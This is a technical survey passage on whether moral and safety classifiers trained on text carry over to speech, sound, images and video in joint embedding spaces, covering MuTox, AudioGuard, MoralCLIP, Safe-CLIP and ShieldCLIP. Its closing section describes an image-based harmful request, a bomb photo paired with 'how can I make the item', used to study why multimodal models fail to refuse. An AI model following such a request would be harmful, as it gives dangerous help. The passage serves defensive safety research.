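SONAR can train its speech encoders on matching pairs alone, because the frozen text encoder supplies fixed targets that already differ from sentence to sentence. CLIP trains both of its encoders from scratch, so with matching pairs alone they could bring the error to zero by giving every input the same vector, a failure known as collapse. CLIP's contrastive loss prevents this by also penalizing similarity between images and wrong captions.

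The choice of loss also affects the modality gap. CLIP's loss lets a constant offset between images and text survive training, but squared error penalizes such an offset directly. If $g$ is the average of $s_i - t_i$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|s_i - t_i\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|s_i - t_i - g\|^2$$

The first term on the right is zero only when speech and text have the same average embedding. A threshold learned from text should therefore work better on SONAR's speech vectors than on CLIP's image vectors, although Duquenne and colleagues tested search and translation, not classifiers.

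In one test, a text decoder trained only on text embeddings received speech embeddings instead. It translated French speech into English with a BLEU score of 33.3 (BLEU measures overlap with human translations, up to 100). Whisper Large v2, an OpenAI speech model trained on thousands of hours of translated French speech, scored 34.9.

Small details transfer less well, and changing one can reverse a moral judgment. One search test required finding the right English sentence among versions with a changed name, number or cause. The error rate was 4.8% for French text and 12.3% for French speech, on closely related test sets. For Russian, it was 6.5% for text and 24.6% for speech.

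The same loss also discourages the encoder from representing tone of voice. If an actor says "You are so smart" once with admiration and once with contempt, both recordings have the same transcript and so the same target. The loss is lowest when both embeddings equal that target, which would make them identical.

### MuTox and unseen languages

In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) used SONAR to detect toxic speech, which they define as profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and threats or bullying. They collected labels for 20,000 short clips in each of English and Spanish, and for 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Their classifier, a three-layer network with about 600,000 parameters, takes a SONAR vector from speech or text and returns a toxicity score.

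In the main test, the classifier was trained on English and Spanish only and run on the other 28 languages. The average AUC was 0.77 when SONAR embedded the speech directly and 0.78 when Whisper transcribed the clip first and SONAR embedded the transcript. Adding labelled speech from the 28 languages to the training data raised both figures by only 0.02 or 0.03, so the classifier's performance in those languages came mostly from its English and Spanish training.

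The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Test language | Languages in the training data | AUC, speech embedded directly | AUC, transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | all 30 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | all 30 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | English and Spanish | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Vietnamese | English and Spanish | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Greek | English and Spanish | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Italian | English and Spanish | 0.60 | 0.60 |

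Oddly, direct classification worked worse in the two languages with the most training data than in any other language except Italian. This may be because Costa-jussà and colleagues used a list of toxic words to select many of the clips for the other 28 languages, which probably made the toxic clips easier to recognize. Some of the figures are also uncertain because they are based on few toxic clips. The Bengali test set, for example, has only 38.

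Within English, however, both columns use the same clips and classifier, so the 0.12 difference must come from the embeddings. Whisper learned to transcribe English from 438,000 hours of speech, while SONAR's English speech encoder learned from about 4,000. A stronger speech encoder might close much of this gap.

### Transfer across languages or across modalities

MuTox is sometimes called a zero-shot detector because it was tested on languages it was not trained on, such as Dutch and Greek. The training data for the main test included about 37,000 labelled speech clips in English and Spanish, along with 21,924 English comments from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. Because the classifier was trained partly on speech, its results do not show how well a classifier trained only on text would work on speech.

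An easy way to test this would be to train the same network on the written comments alone, run it on the English clips, and compare its results with those of a version trained on speech. Costa-jussà and colleagues do not report this experiment.

The Spanish results suggest that judgments learned partly from speech can also carry over to text, at least when the training data includes text in another language. The training data contained labelled Spanish speech but no Spanish text, yet the classifier did better on Spanish transcripts than on Spanish speech. The scores for speech and transcripts had a correlation of 0.79, so they often agreed but were not interchangeable.

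### Transcribing first

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) provides a clearer test of text-only training. It uses a cascade in which Whisper transcribes a recording and a second model, TextGuard, judges the transcript. TextGuard is the language model Gemma 3, fine-tuned on written examples to label a text as safe or as one of 15 kinds of unsafe content, such as fraud or self-harm. On the paper's main speech test, the cascade correctly classified 93.6% of recordings as safe or unsafe.

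Part of this success comes from preparing the model for transcription errors. Kang and colleagues turned written examples into synthetic speech and had a speech recognizer transcribe them, which introduced realistic mistakes and left out punctuation. Without this step, accuracy was 90.2%.

Training TextGuard on English alone also improved its performance in other languages. Its F1 score rose by 0.21 over the untuned model in English and by 0.13 to 0.17 in 16 other languages. It still scored much higher in English (0.86) than in French (0.69) or Hindi (0.56).

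These tests are easier than real moderation. Much of the speech is synthetic, Google Translate produced the foreign-language texts, and the researchers kept only examples on which all three annotators agreed. Real abuse often contains slang, and speakers may switch languages within a sentence. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) reports that speech recognizers make many errors on such speech.

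### Harm in the tone of voice

"You are so smart, you are a genius" can be praise or mockery. A system that receives only a transcript, even a perfect one, has to give both the same score. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTone*, measured how much this matters in 52,062 Mandarin clips. Eleven native speakers labelled the clips and noted whether the toxicity came from specific words or from a tone, such as anger, impatience, sarcasm or threat.

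The researchers then trained small classifiers on different kinds of input. The acoustic features come from XLS-R, a speech model trained without transcripts, and the emotion features come from a model trained to represent emotion in speech. All figures are percentages:

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (SONAR) | 56.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 |
| Speech (SONAR) | 58.4 | 50.3 | 54.0 |
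| Acoustic features | 59.4 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Emotion features | 57.5 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| Transcript and emotion features | 56.4 | 70.1 | 62.5 |
| Transcript, acoustic and emotion features | 64.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |

Adding emotion features to the transcript let the classifier find about 180 more of the 1,672 toxic clips in the test set, with almost no change in precision. Emotion features alone gave an F1 score slightly below the 48.6 that a classifier would get by calling every clip toxic, probably because people can be angry without being abusive. SONAR's speech vectors did worse than its transcript vectors, as they had in English and Spanish. A speech encoder trained to match transcript vectors is unlikely to do better than they do.

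The acoustic features also contain some information about words, so part of the improvement may come from making up for transcription errors rather than from tone.

However, Luo and colleagues' collection probably understates how often tone matters. They started with 770,000 clips and kept mainly those whose transcripts a text classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity. This step would have removed most clips with polite words and a cruel tone before anyone listened to them. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, since they also used text classifiers to choose clips.

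Luo and colleagues also ran MuTox on their ToxicTone test set without retraining it. It found only 21.7% of the toxic clips, and its accuracy was 67.2%, slightly below the 67.9% from labeling every clip harmless. On MuTox's own Mandarin test set, it had an AUC of nearly 0.8. The threshold may partly explain the poor result on ToxicTone, and so may ToxicTone's definition of toxicity, which includes sarcasm.

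In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can detect harm in the voice. Of their 32,561 English clips, 6,728 are toxic only because of how they sound. They had GPT-4o write harmless sentences and a speech generator read them in voices chosen to sound menacing or sexual. They also added recordings from existing collections. Models had to identify whether the toxicity came from the words, the voice or both. For toxicity in the voice, GPT-4o Audio had an F1 score of 0.3%, Qwen2-Audio 3.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19.6%. A detector trained on the new labels reached 83.3%.

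GPT-4o Audio almost never reported a toxic voice, but it was still 71.5% accurate at this because most clips did not have one. These models are one or two generations old, so newer ones may do better. The detector's own score may be too high, because many of the clips are synthetic and it could have learned to recognize the speech generator's voices. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a frightening tone counts as toxic here, but it could come from an actor in a ghost story.

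A joint space can capture tone of voice if its training text describes it. *Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (2026) trains a model to match recordings with descriptions such as "A speaker in a happy tone", and the model can recognize emotions without training on emotion labels. A moral classifier for this space would need training sentences that describe tone of voice. ETHICS would be of little use because its scenarios describe what the narrator did and seldom mention how anyone sounded.

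### Joint spaces for other sounds

A gunshot or a scream has no transcript. CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound, uses the same contrastive loss but replaces the image encoder with an audio encoder. It learns from recordings paired with descriptions, such as "a dog barks in the distance". In principle, one could train a classifier on the text embeddings of moral sentences and run it on sounds, as Jeong and colleagues did with photographs.

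Sankaran and colleagues came close to this experiment, though they used abusive speech in ten Indian languages and two written labels instead of a text-trained classifier. CLAP had learned only from English descriptions, so it could hardly have understood the words and must have relied mostly on how the speakers sounded. Each clip got the label with the more similar embedding. The measure is macro-F1 over the two classes, for which guessing would give about 50%:

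| Label for abuse | Label for normal speech | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "This audio contains abusive speech." | "... normal speech." | 53.6% |
| "Audio of someone being abusive, aggressive, or hateful." | "... calm, respectful conversation." | 64.3% |
| "The speaker is using offensive or hateful language." | "... polite and neutral language." | 65.2% |
| "This is an example of verbal abuse or hate speech." | "... normal, non-offensive conversation." | 65.6% |

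The plainest wording was barely better than guessing, and the best wording gained 12 points without any change to the model. Choosing the best wording requires labelled recordings, so a user without them could not know which result to expect.

A classifier trained on labelled recordings, with CLAP's encoder unchanged, reached 76.6%, so the audio embeddings contain much more information about abuse than can be extracted using the written labels. This information does not depend on the joint space, because Wav2Vec2-base, a speech encoder trained without any text, reached 77.2% in the same test. The link to text therefore brought no advantage when labelled recordings were available.

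The classifier also did almost as well on a language that was not in its training data. As with MuTox, the judgment carried over between languages more easily than between text and sound.

### Binding sound through images or language

CLAP covers only sound and text, while ImageBind and LanguageBind each bring more modalities into one space. ImageBind trains every other modality to match images. It never trains on pairs of sound and text, but the two become aligned because a bark and the word "dog" both lie near pictures of dogs. LanguageBind instead trains every other modality to match text.

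Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Embedding*, compared both with their own model on 696 video clips. For each sound, a model had to find the matching video frame or description. The table shows how often the right answer was among the first ten, which would happen 1.4% of the time by chance:

| Model | Trained to match sound with | Sound to image | Sound to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | images | 71.8% | 40.4% |
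| LanguageBind | text | 36.5% | 54.7% |
| Fusion Embedding, first generation | text | 41.8% | 58.8% |

Each model performs much better on the pair it was trained on, but still performs far above chance on the untrained pair. A classifier trained on text would depend on ImageBind's link between sound and text, which is indirect. That link would be weakest for sounds whose source is usually out of view, such as a scream from another room.

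A less obvious problem with LanguageBind is that its supposedly shared language space has split into at least two. The model gives each modality its own copy of the text encoder and continues to train the copies separately. When Tonmoy and colleagues embedded identical captions with the sound and image copies, the average cosine similarity was only 0.553, whereas identical encoders would give 1.

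A classifier meant to work for all modalities can fail if the text encoder for sound places sentences differently from the text encoder for images. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the classifier flags any vector whose first number is above 0. The text encoder for images places a sentence about an assault at (0.6, 0.8) and one about a picnic at (−0.6, 0.8), so the classifier gets both right. Now suppose the text encoder for sound rotates every vector anticlockwise by 56 degrees, so that the old and new positions have a cosine similarity of 0.56. The assault sentence moves to about (−0.33, 0.94) and the picnic sentence to (−1.00, −0.05). The sound of an assault should lie near the new position of the assault sentence, so the classifier would miss it.

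The difference between the two encoders may not be a simple rotation, and average similarity does not measure how far the directions related to harm have moved. Developers can avoid the problem by training a separate classifier for each modality on the same labelled sentences, embedded with that modality's own text encoder.

Tonmoy and colleagues add sound to a finished model for text, images and video. They freeze the model, including its text encoder, and train only a connector that maps sound into the existing embedding space. A classifier trained on the model's text embeddings would therefore remain valid after sound is added. They did not test moral or safety judgments. Some offset between modalities remains, since subtracting each modality's mean embedding raised their score for matching sounds to images from 39.7% to 41.8%.

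### Judging the sound and the words separately

For non-speech sound, Kang and colleagues used SoundGuard, a classifier trained on labelled audio, rather than a joint space. Their full system, AudioGuard, combines SoundGuard with TextGuard. SoundGuard scores a recording for harmful sounds, such as gunfire or cries of distress, and for features of the speaker, such as a child's voice or a particular celebrity's voice. Written rules then combine the scores from both parts. One rule might block a recording if it scores at least 0.5 for both a child's voice and sexual content. Neither score alone would justify blocking, because most recordings of children are harmless and adults may be allowed to discuss sex.

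On a speech test, AudioGuard got both the speaker and the content right for 83.2% of recordings, compared with 35.7% for Google's Gemini 3. Almost all of this difference comes from identifying speakers, since Gemini 3 scored 93.4% and TextGuard 93.6% when only the content counted. SoundGuard had been trained to recognize more than 6,000 public figures, and a general model may be unable or unwilling to name people by their voices. The test is therefore weak evidence of which system has better judgment.

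AudioGuard scored 87.6% on non-speech sounds. The comparison with Gemini 3 is less certain, because the paper gives that model 74.9% in one table and 57.3% in another for what appears to be the same task.

Accuracy depends on the thresholds here too. It averaged 86.6% on the three main tests with all thresholds at 0.5, but fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. Users can change a rule or threshold without retraining the system, but they need labelled recordings to know which values work.

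AudioGuard would also miss some of the harm that ToxicTone contains. SoundGuard has no label for sarcasm or contempt, so a mocking "you are a genius" could pass both checks. Sounds without words can also be ambiguous, since gunfire in a film can sound the same as gunfire in a street. Kang and colleagues include harmless recordings with alarming sounds, such as sirens in films, to test for false alarms.

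### Video as a collection of frames

The simplest way to judge a video is to score its frames as separate pictures. Jeong and colleagues did this with the classifier they had trained on ETHICS sentences. They averaged its scores over the frames of each clip and called the clip violent if the average was above 0.7. This method correctly classified 72.7% of the short YouTube clips in Real Life Violence Situations, compared with 50% for guessing.

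They also report an F-measure of 0.757, with the same extra weight on recall as in their image tests. If they used all 2,000 clips, the two figures together imply that the method flagged about 77% of the violent clips and 32% of the non-violent ones. This is evidence of transfer from text to video, but the method would produce too many false alarms for most uses. The researchers also used a threshold of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5. If they chose it by looking at results on video, the test was not fully zero-shot.

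For longer videos, they took one frame per second from clips in XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes, and plotted the scores over time. In their examples, the scores rise when someone uses a gun or a fight breaks out. Such plots could help a moderator find the relevant part of a long recording, though a few examples are not enough to tell how often the plots would point to the wrong part.

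Averaging frame scores works better for short clips than for long ones. In a one-minute video with three seconds of violence, if the violent frames score 0.95 and the rest 0.3, the average is only 0.33, far below the threshold. Using the highest score instead would catch the violence, but a single false alarm would then flag the whole video. With 60 frames and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, 45% of harmless videos would be flagged. Mistakes on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with the length of the video.

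An average also ignores the order of the frames, as does taking the highest score. If a clip of a man helping someone up from the ground is played backwards, it looks like a man pushing someone down. Both versions contain the same frames, so either method gives them the same score.

Cause and outcome also depend on the order of events. A single frame of one person striking another does not show who attacked first, and a frame of a car hitting a cyclist does not show whether the driver stopped to help. Scoring frames separately does not capture how they are connected.

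A model that embeds video directly, such as Gemini Embedding 2, could in principle represent the order of events. Whether it does probably depends on its training data. CLIP could do well on its contrastive training task largely without representing word order. A video encoder trained the same way could likewise do well largely without distinguishing helping someone up from pushing them down, unless the data included pairs of clips that differ mainly in the order of events.

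## Retraining the shared space on moral or safety labels

Most of the methods described so far leave the encoders unchanged and are used to find moral information in a space arranged mainly by subject and appearance. Other methods retrain the encoders on moral or safety labels, so that these labels influence where each input lies in the space. MoralCLIP, by Condez and colleagues, brings inputs with similar moral content together, which should make that content easier to detect. Safe-CLIP and its 2026 successor, ShieldCLIP, instead move unsafe inputs towards harmless ones, which makes unsafe content harder to retrieve or generate.

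### MoralCLIP's loss

MoralCLIP starts from the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and retrains all its layers to lower a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{moral}}$$

The first is CLIP's usual contrastive loss. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the moral term, and values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. The moral term is

$$L_{\text{moral}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\left(\frac{\cos(v_i,t_j)}{\tau} - m_{ij}\right)^2$$

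where $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $t_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$ and $\tau$ is a temperature of 0.07. The set $P$ contains every combination of an image and a caption in the batch except the matching pairs. The target $m_{ij}$ depends on how far the moral labels of the image, $A$, overlap with those of the caption, $B$:

$$m_{ij} = 2\,\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} - 1$$

Each moral foundation has one label for its virtue and one for its vice, such as care and harm. If an image is labeled care and loyalty and a caption is labeled care and purity, they share one of three labels, so the target is 2 × 1/3 − 1, or −0.33. Identical labels give a target of 1, and no shared labels give −1. A picture of a nurse labeled only care and a picture of a beating labeled only harm would therefore get a target of −1, although both concern the same foundation.

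Because the loss divides the cosine by 0.07, a target of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.07. This could explain why similarities between images and text in Condez and colleagues' examples were between 0.2 and 0.5 in CLIP but below 0.1 in MoralCLIP. They suggest that the model's moral focus and its indirectly labelled captions are responsible, but the formula alone would produce such low values. A threshold chosen for CLIP would be useless in this space. The moral term also gives little reason to expect a smaller modality gap, since it keeps the embeddings of a photograph and a caption almost at right angles even when their moral labels are identical.

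### Labels from a classifier

Condez and colleagues first converted SMID's ratings into labels. They labeled a photograph a virtue or a vice for a foundation if people found it clearly good or bad overall and clearly relevant to that foundation. After dropping borderline cases, they had 2,401 photographs. Because one overall moral rating decides between virtue and vice for all five foundations, no SMID photograph can be labeled as both loyalty and harm, even if it shows both, as a picture of gang members defending each other might.

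This was too little data for contrastive training, so they used the photographs to train an image classifier called the Visual Moral Compass. It labelled another 10,602 images from ImageNet and 1,997 from LAION, and all the LAION images were neutral. The classifier labelled 84% of the full set of 15,000 images. A captioning model then described each image, and each caption got the same labels as its image without anyone judging the text.

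A model trained on these labels can copy the classifier's systematic errors. If the classifier treated every uniform as a sign of respect for authority, MoralCLIP would learn to do the same, and a test with labels from the same classifier would count this as a success. Condez and colleagues therefore used only SMID photographs as queries in their main retrieval test. They also had students label 200 images from the dataset, with three students per image. In the table, 0 means no better agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, except in the last column, which gives the classifier's F1 score on SMID:

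| Foundation | Agreement among students | Classifier and student majority | F1 on SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 | 0.451 | 0.844 |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 0.233 | 0.712 |
| Loyalty | 0.293 | 0.338 | 0.807 |
| Authority | 0.217 | 0.024 | 0.811 |
| Purity | 0.397 | 0.216 | 0.807 |

Condez and colleagues conclude that the labels are suitable for training. That conclusion is reasonable for care, but on authority the classifier agreed with the students hardly more often than it would have by chance, even though it had done well on SMID. The classifier may have learned patterns that hold only in SMID, or the students may have understood authority differently from SMID's raters. Either way, MoralCLIP learned about authority mostly from labels that these students would not have given.

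### Retrieval by moral content

To test the new space, Condez and colleagues used each item as a search query and ranked the others by cosine similarity. A result counted as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. The score, mean average precision, is higher when relevant results come earlier. If the only relevant results are first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, for an average of 0.83. The table gives the mean over all queries as a percentage:

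| Model | Image to image | Text to text | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 43.9 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
| CLIP retrained on the same pairs, no moral term | 43.0 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| The same, with swapped captions and images | 53.8 | 46.3 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| MoralCLIP | 65.5 | 58.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| MoralCLIP, with altered copies of the images | 71.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 66.8 |

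The third row is a control in which CLIP was retrained on the same images and captions without the moral term. This barely helped, so MoralCLIP's improvement came from the labels and not from more exposure to morally charged pictures. The model in the fourth row also had no moral term, but the researchers swapped captions or images between items with the same labels. The swaps gave the model information about the labels, which probably explains its better results.

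The test is small, with about 120 SMID photographs if the researchers held out 5% as they describe. It also measures almost the same thing that the moral term trains, which is whether items with shared labels lie close together. Some labels are common, so even a random order would score well above zero, but the paper does not give that score. Virtuous, bad and neutral images also still overlap heavily. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well they form separate clusters, the best version of MoralCLIP scored 0.107 and CLIP scored 0.013.

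Condez and colleagues did not test ordinary object recognition, or whether MoralCLIP can still match a picture with its own caption, so it is unknown whether the moral training weakened the model's general ability. One of their examples suggests that it did. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs. MoralCLIP returned pictures of people working together, two people talking, a soldier, and companionship with a dog. These results are useful for finding pictures of cooperation and respect, but not for finding a handshake.

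### Safe-CLIP: moving unsafe inputs

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) wanted CLIP to ignore unsafe content and represent only the harmless part of an input. They built a dataset of 165,000 sets, each containing a safe image and caption and an unsafe version of both. The safe images and captions came from MS-COCO. To make the unsafe versions, a language model rewrote each caption to include one of 20 kinds of unsafe content, such as violence or nudity, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption.

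Let $E$ be an encoder during retraining and $E_0$ a frozen copy of the original. For a safe input $s$ and its unsafe version $u$, the central part of the loss is

$$L = -\cos\left(E(u),\,E_0(s)\right) - \cos\left(E(s),\,E_0(s)\right)$$

The first term moves the unsafe input to where CLIP originally put the safe one, and the second keeps the safe input where it was. Safe-CLIP applies both terms to images and text, and adds contrastive terms that do the same across modalities.

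On safe inputs, Safe-CLIP became better at retrieval but worse at classification. The right photograph ranked first for 45.9% of safe captions, up from 36.8%, because the model had trained on pairs from the same collection. But when Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) repeated this training for *SafeR-CLIP*, zero-shot accuracy on 11 image classification datasets fell from 74.3% to 52.2%. A control model trained only on the safe pairs scored 67.3%, so about a third of the loss came from retraining on this narrow collection and the rest from moving the unsafe inputs.

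Yousaf and colleagues attribute much of the damage to badly matched pairs. In one pair, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe caption describes a cake and fruit. Training then moves a scene with a child towards a scene without one, for no reason related to safety. Their method, SafeR-CLIP, searches the dataset for the safe caption closest to the unsafe one, here a description of a child at a table with some food. SafeR-CLIP raised the average accuracy to 60.2%, still 14 points below ordinary CLIP.

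### ShieldCLIP and the four cases

Safe-CLIP treats every generated caption and picture as unsafe. *ShieldCLIP* shows that many are not. Its dataset of 195,000 sets has a separate safety label for each generated caption and each generated picture, which gives four cases:

| Generated caption | Generated picture | Share of pairs | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both near their original positions |
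| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Keeps the caption in place and moves the picture |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Keeps the picture in place and moves the caption |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Moves both, and keeps them matched to each other |

For example, if a caption about fraud produces a picture of an ordinary office, Safe-CLIP would move both the caption and the picture, although the picture shows nothing harmful. If a harmless caption about an operating room produces a disturbing picture of surgery, ShieldCLIP moves only the picture. ShieldCLIP moves an unsafe item towards its original safe version, and also towards its partner in the generated pair if that partner is safe.

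"Unsafe" content here need not be immoral, as the operating room example shows. The dataset's 28 categories include blood, suffering and mental health issues, none of which implies that anyone has done wrong. A language model labelled the captions, and Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet labelled the pictures, so ShieldCLIP can learn Q16's tendency to flag harmless objects. When people checked 1,000 pairs, they agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the picture labels.

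The following table compares the methods in percentages. The first three rows show how often the top result for an unsafe query was harmful. The next two show how often Stable Diffusion, with each model as its text encoder, produced a harmful picture from I2P, a set of prompts written by users of image generators. The last row shows the average zero-shot accuracy on six ordinary image collections.

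| Test | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption returns a harmful picture | 95.2 | 62.9 | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe picture returns a harmful caption | 95.4 | 71.2 | 23.1 | 20.8 |
| Unsafe SMID photograph returns a harmful caption | 41.4 | 34.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 |
| Harmful generated pictures, by Q16 and NudeNet | 38.1 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| Harmful generated pictures, by LlavaGuard | 24.8 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
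| Ordinary accuracy | 80.2 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |

Q16 and NudeNet had labelled ShieldCLIP's training pictures, so the model could have learned to pass those two detectors in particular. LlavaGuard, which had no part in the training, also found far fewer harmful pictures with ShieldCLIP.

Much of ShieldCLIP's improvement over Safe-CLIP comes from its new dataset. Safe-CLIP's rate of harmful pictures on I2P fell from 21.8% to 8.1% when it was trained on ShieldCLIP's data without the separate labels. The four-case loss accounts for the remaining drop to 3.5%. The loss did not help with caption retrieval, where Safe-CLIP trained on the same data returned harmful captions for 15.2% of the dataset's unsafe pictures, compared with 20.8% for ShieldCLIP.

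The result for SafeR-CLIP on SMID photographs is less certain. In a similar test, Yousaf and colleagues had measured rates of only 3.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 96.3% for ordinary CLIP, so these rates depend heavily on which captions are available to retrieve.

ShieldCLIP kept most of CLIP's ordinary accuracy, although its score on food photographs fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. These results are not directly comparable with the average loss of 22 points that Yousaf and colleagues measured for Safe-CLIP on 11 datasets, because only one of those datasets, Caltech-101, was among the six collections used to test ShieldCLIP. Giving more weight to moving unsafe inputs cut the rate of harmful captions from 20.8% to 8.2%, but the generated pictures became less realistic and matched their prompts less well.

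### Detecting or suppressing

Safe-CLIP's loss is lowest when $E(u)$ and $E(s)$ both point in the direction of $E_0(s)$. If all embeddings have length 1, the unsafe and safe inputs then have identical embeddings, and any classifier that uses only these embeddings must give them the same score. Perfect suppression would therefore make it impossible to detect the unsafe input in these pairs. MoralCLIP's loss instead pushes the embeddings of a picture of harm and a caption about care apart, by giving them a low target similarity.

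Real training stops well short of this point. To test how much Safe-CLIP still distinguishes, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, used unsafe pictures as queries and counted how often the matching unsafe caption ranked first. Among unsafe captions only, CLIP ranked the correct caption first 72.8% of the time and Safe-CLIP 56.0%. With safe captions added, CLIP's rate fell to 67.1% and Safe-CLIP's to 32.1%. Safe-CLIP often ranked a safe caption above the correct unsafe one, as its makers intended, but a moderator using it to search for unsafe material would miss much of it.

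An example in *ShieldCLIP* shows how this could affect a cascade. The multimodal model LLaVA described the sink in a photograph as full of red liquid that appeared to be blood, and inferred that someone was injured. It described dirty water and a toothbrush when Safe-CLIP was its image encoder, and a red and white sink in a bathroom when ShieldCLIP was. Neither of the last two descriptions would give a text model any evidence of an injury.

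Condez and colleagues call Safe-CLIP's approach "counterproductive for moral classification". Their own results support this only weakly, since Safe-CLIP scored slightly higher than ordinary CLIP in all four retrieval tests. Safe-CLIP is also the larger model, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. None of these studies trained a moral classifier on Safe-CLIP or ShieldCLIP embeddings, so they do not show how much of the signal such a classifier would lose.

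The two aims can be compatible if the space keeps safe and unsafe content apart and the system decides later what to return. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues built such a model, HySAC, using hyperbolic space, which is curved and suits hierarchies. Safe captions lie closest to the centre, followed by safe pictures, unsafe captions and unsafe pictures. To get a safe result, the system moves an unsafe query towards the centre before searching. A moderator can skip this step and search for the unsafe material. In the test that combined safe and unsafe captions, HySAC found the matching unsafe caption 80.5% of the time.

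The distance from the centre also works as a classifier. On a set of 442 safe and unsafe images, HySAC had a reported accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 65.3% for Q16. In the same table, HySAC missed 6.8% of the unsafe images but flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. The comparison with Q16 is rough because the error rates in the table are too low to produce these accuracies.

A simpler solution is to run two encoders. A search engine could use ShieldCLIP to choose results and the original CLIP, or MoralCLIP, to detect harmful uploads. This takes more computation, but making the search encoder safer then cannot weaken the detection of harmful uploads.

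### What labelled images add

Jeong and colleagues trained on moral sentences and hoped that the judgment would carry over to pictures. MoralCLIP takes its labels from pictures and applies them to the captions, so the transfer runs from images to text. This avoids the main weakness of text-only training, because the model learns directly how moral content looks in photographs. MoralCLIP also represents several moral concerns in one space, whereas the ETHICS labels mark only whether an action is wrong.

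However, using labelled images does not require retraining the whole space. Prompt tuning on SMID worked well with both encoders frozen, and Zhu and colleagues' regression predicted much of the variation in moral ratings from ordinary CLIP embeddings. Retraining gives moral content more influence on the distances between embeddings. This helps with similarity search, but a classifier can give more weight to the relevant directions without changing the space. Retraining also does not correct biased labels, and it can damage other information, as removing demographic directions can.

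Condez and colleagues discuss the classifier by Jeong and colleagues but do not test it against MoralCLIP. A fair comparison would use the same version of CLIP and the same held-out SMID photographs for three classifiers of identical design:

- one trained on ETHICS sentences, with CLIP frozen
- one trained on labelled SMID photographs, with CLIP frozen
- one trained on the same photographs, using MoralCLIP's embeddings

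The difference in AUC between the first two would measure what labelled images add to text-only transfer, although the two sets of labels also measure slightly different things. The difference between the last two would measure what retraining adds. Testing both encoders on ImageNet would show how much retraining reduces ordinary accuracy.

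## Value transfer in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can describe a photograph, answer questions about it or refuse a request with the same network it uses for text. Developers mostly use written examples to train these models to avoid harm, because unsafe pictures and recordings are harder to collect. Several studies have tested whether that training also governs how the models respond to images and sound.

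### How an image enters a language model

Multimodal language models usually have three parts, which *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes. An image encoder, often CLIP's own, turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A small network called a projector converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the words of the prompt and writes an answer, whereas CLIP only compares the outputs of its two encoders. Models for sound use an audio encoder in the same way.

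Training usually scores only the model's written answer, whereas CLIP's loss directly compares an image's vector with its caption's. Any shared space therefore arises as a by-product inside the language model, which has dozens of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, or hidden state, for every word and every piece of the image.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) measure how far a layer is shared in *OMNIGUARD*. If $x_i$ is the average hidden state for image $i$ and $t_i$ is the average for its caption, their score for $N$ pairs is

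$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(x_i,t_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(x_i,t_j)$$

The score is the average similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs, so averages of 0.7 and 0.5 give a score of 0.2. A layer that gives every input nearly the same vector scores close to zero, even though all its similarities are high. In Molmo-7B, an open model for images and text, the score peaked at layer 22 of 28, so images and text align most closely by this measure after the language model has done much of its processing. For speech and transcripts in LLaMA-Omni, the score peaked at layer 21 of 32.

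### Recognising, judging and acting

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who sends a photograph of a bomb and asks, "How can I make the item in the image?" If the model gives instructions, it may have failed to recognise the bomb. It may also have recognised the bomb but failed to judge the request as dangerous. Or its hidden states may have represented the request as dangerous without this leading to a refusal.

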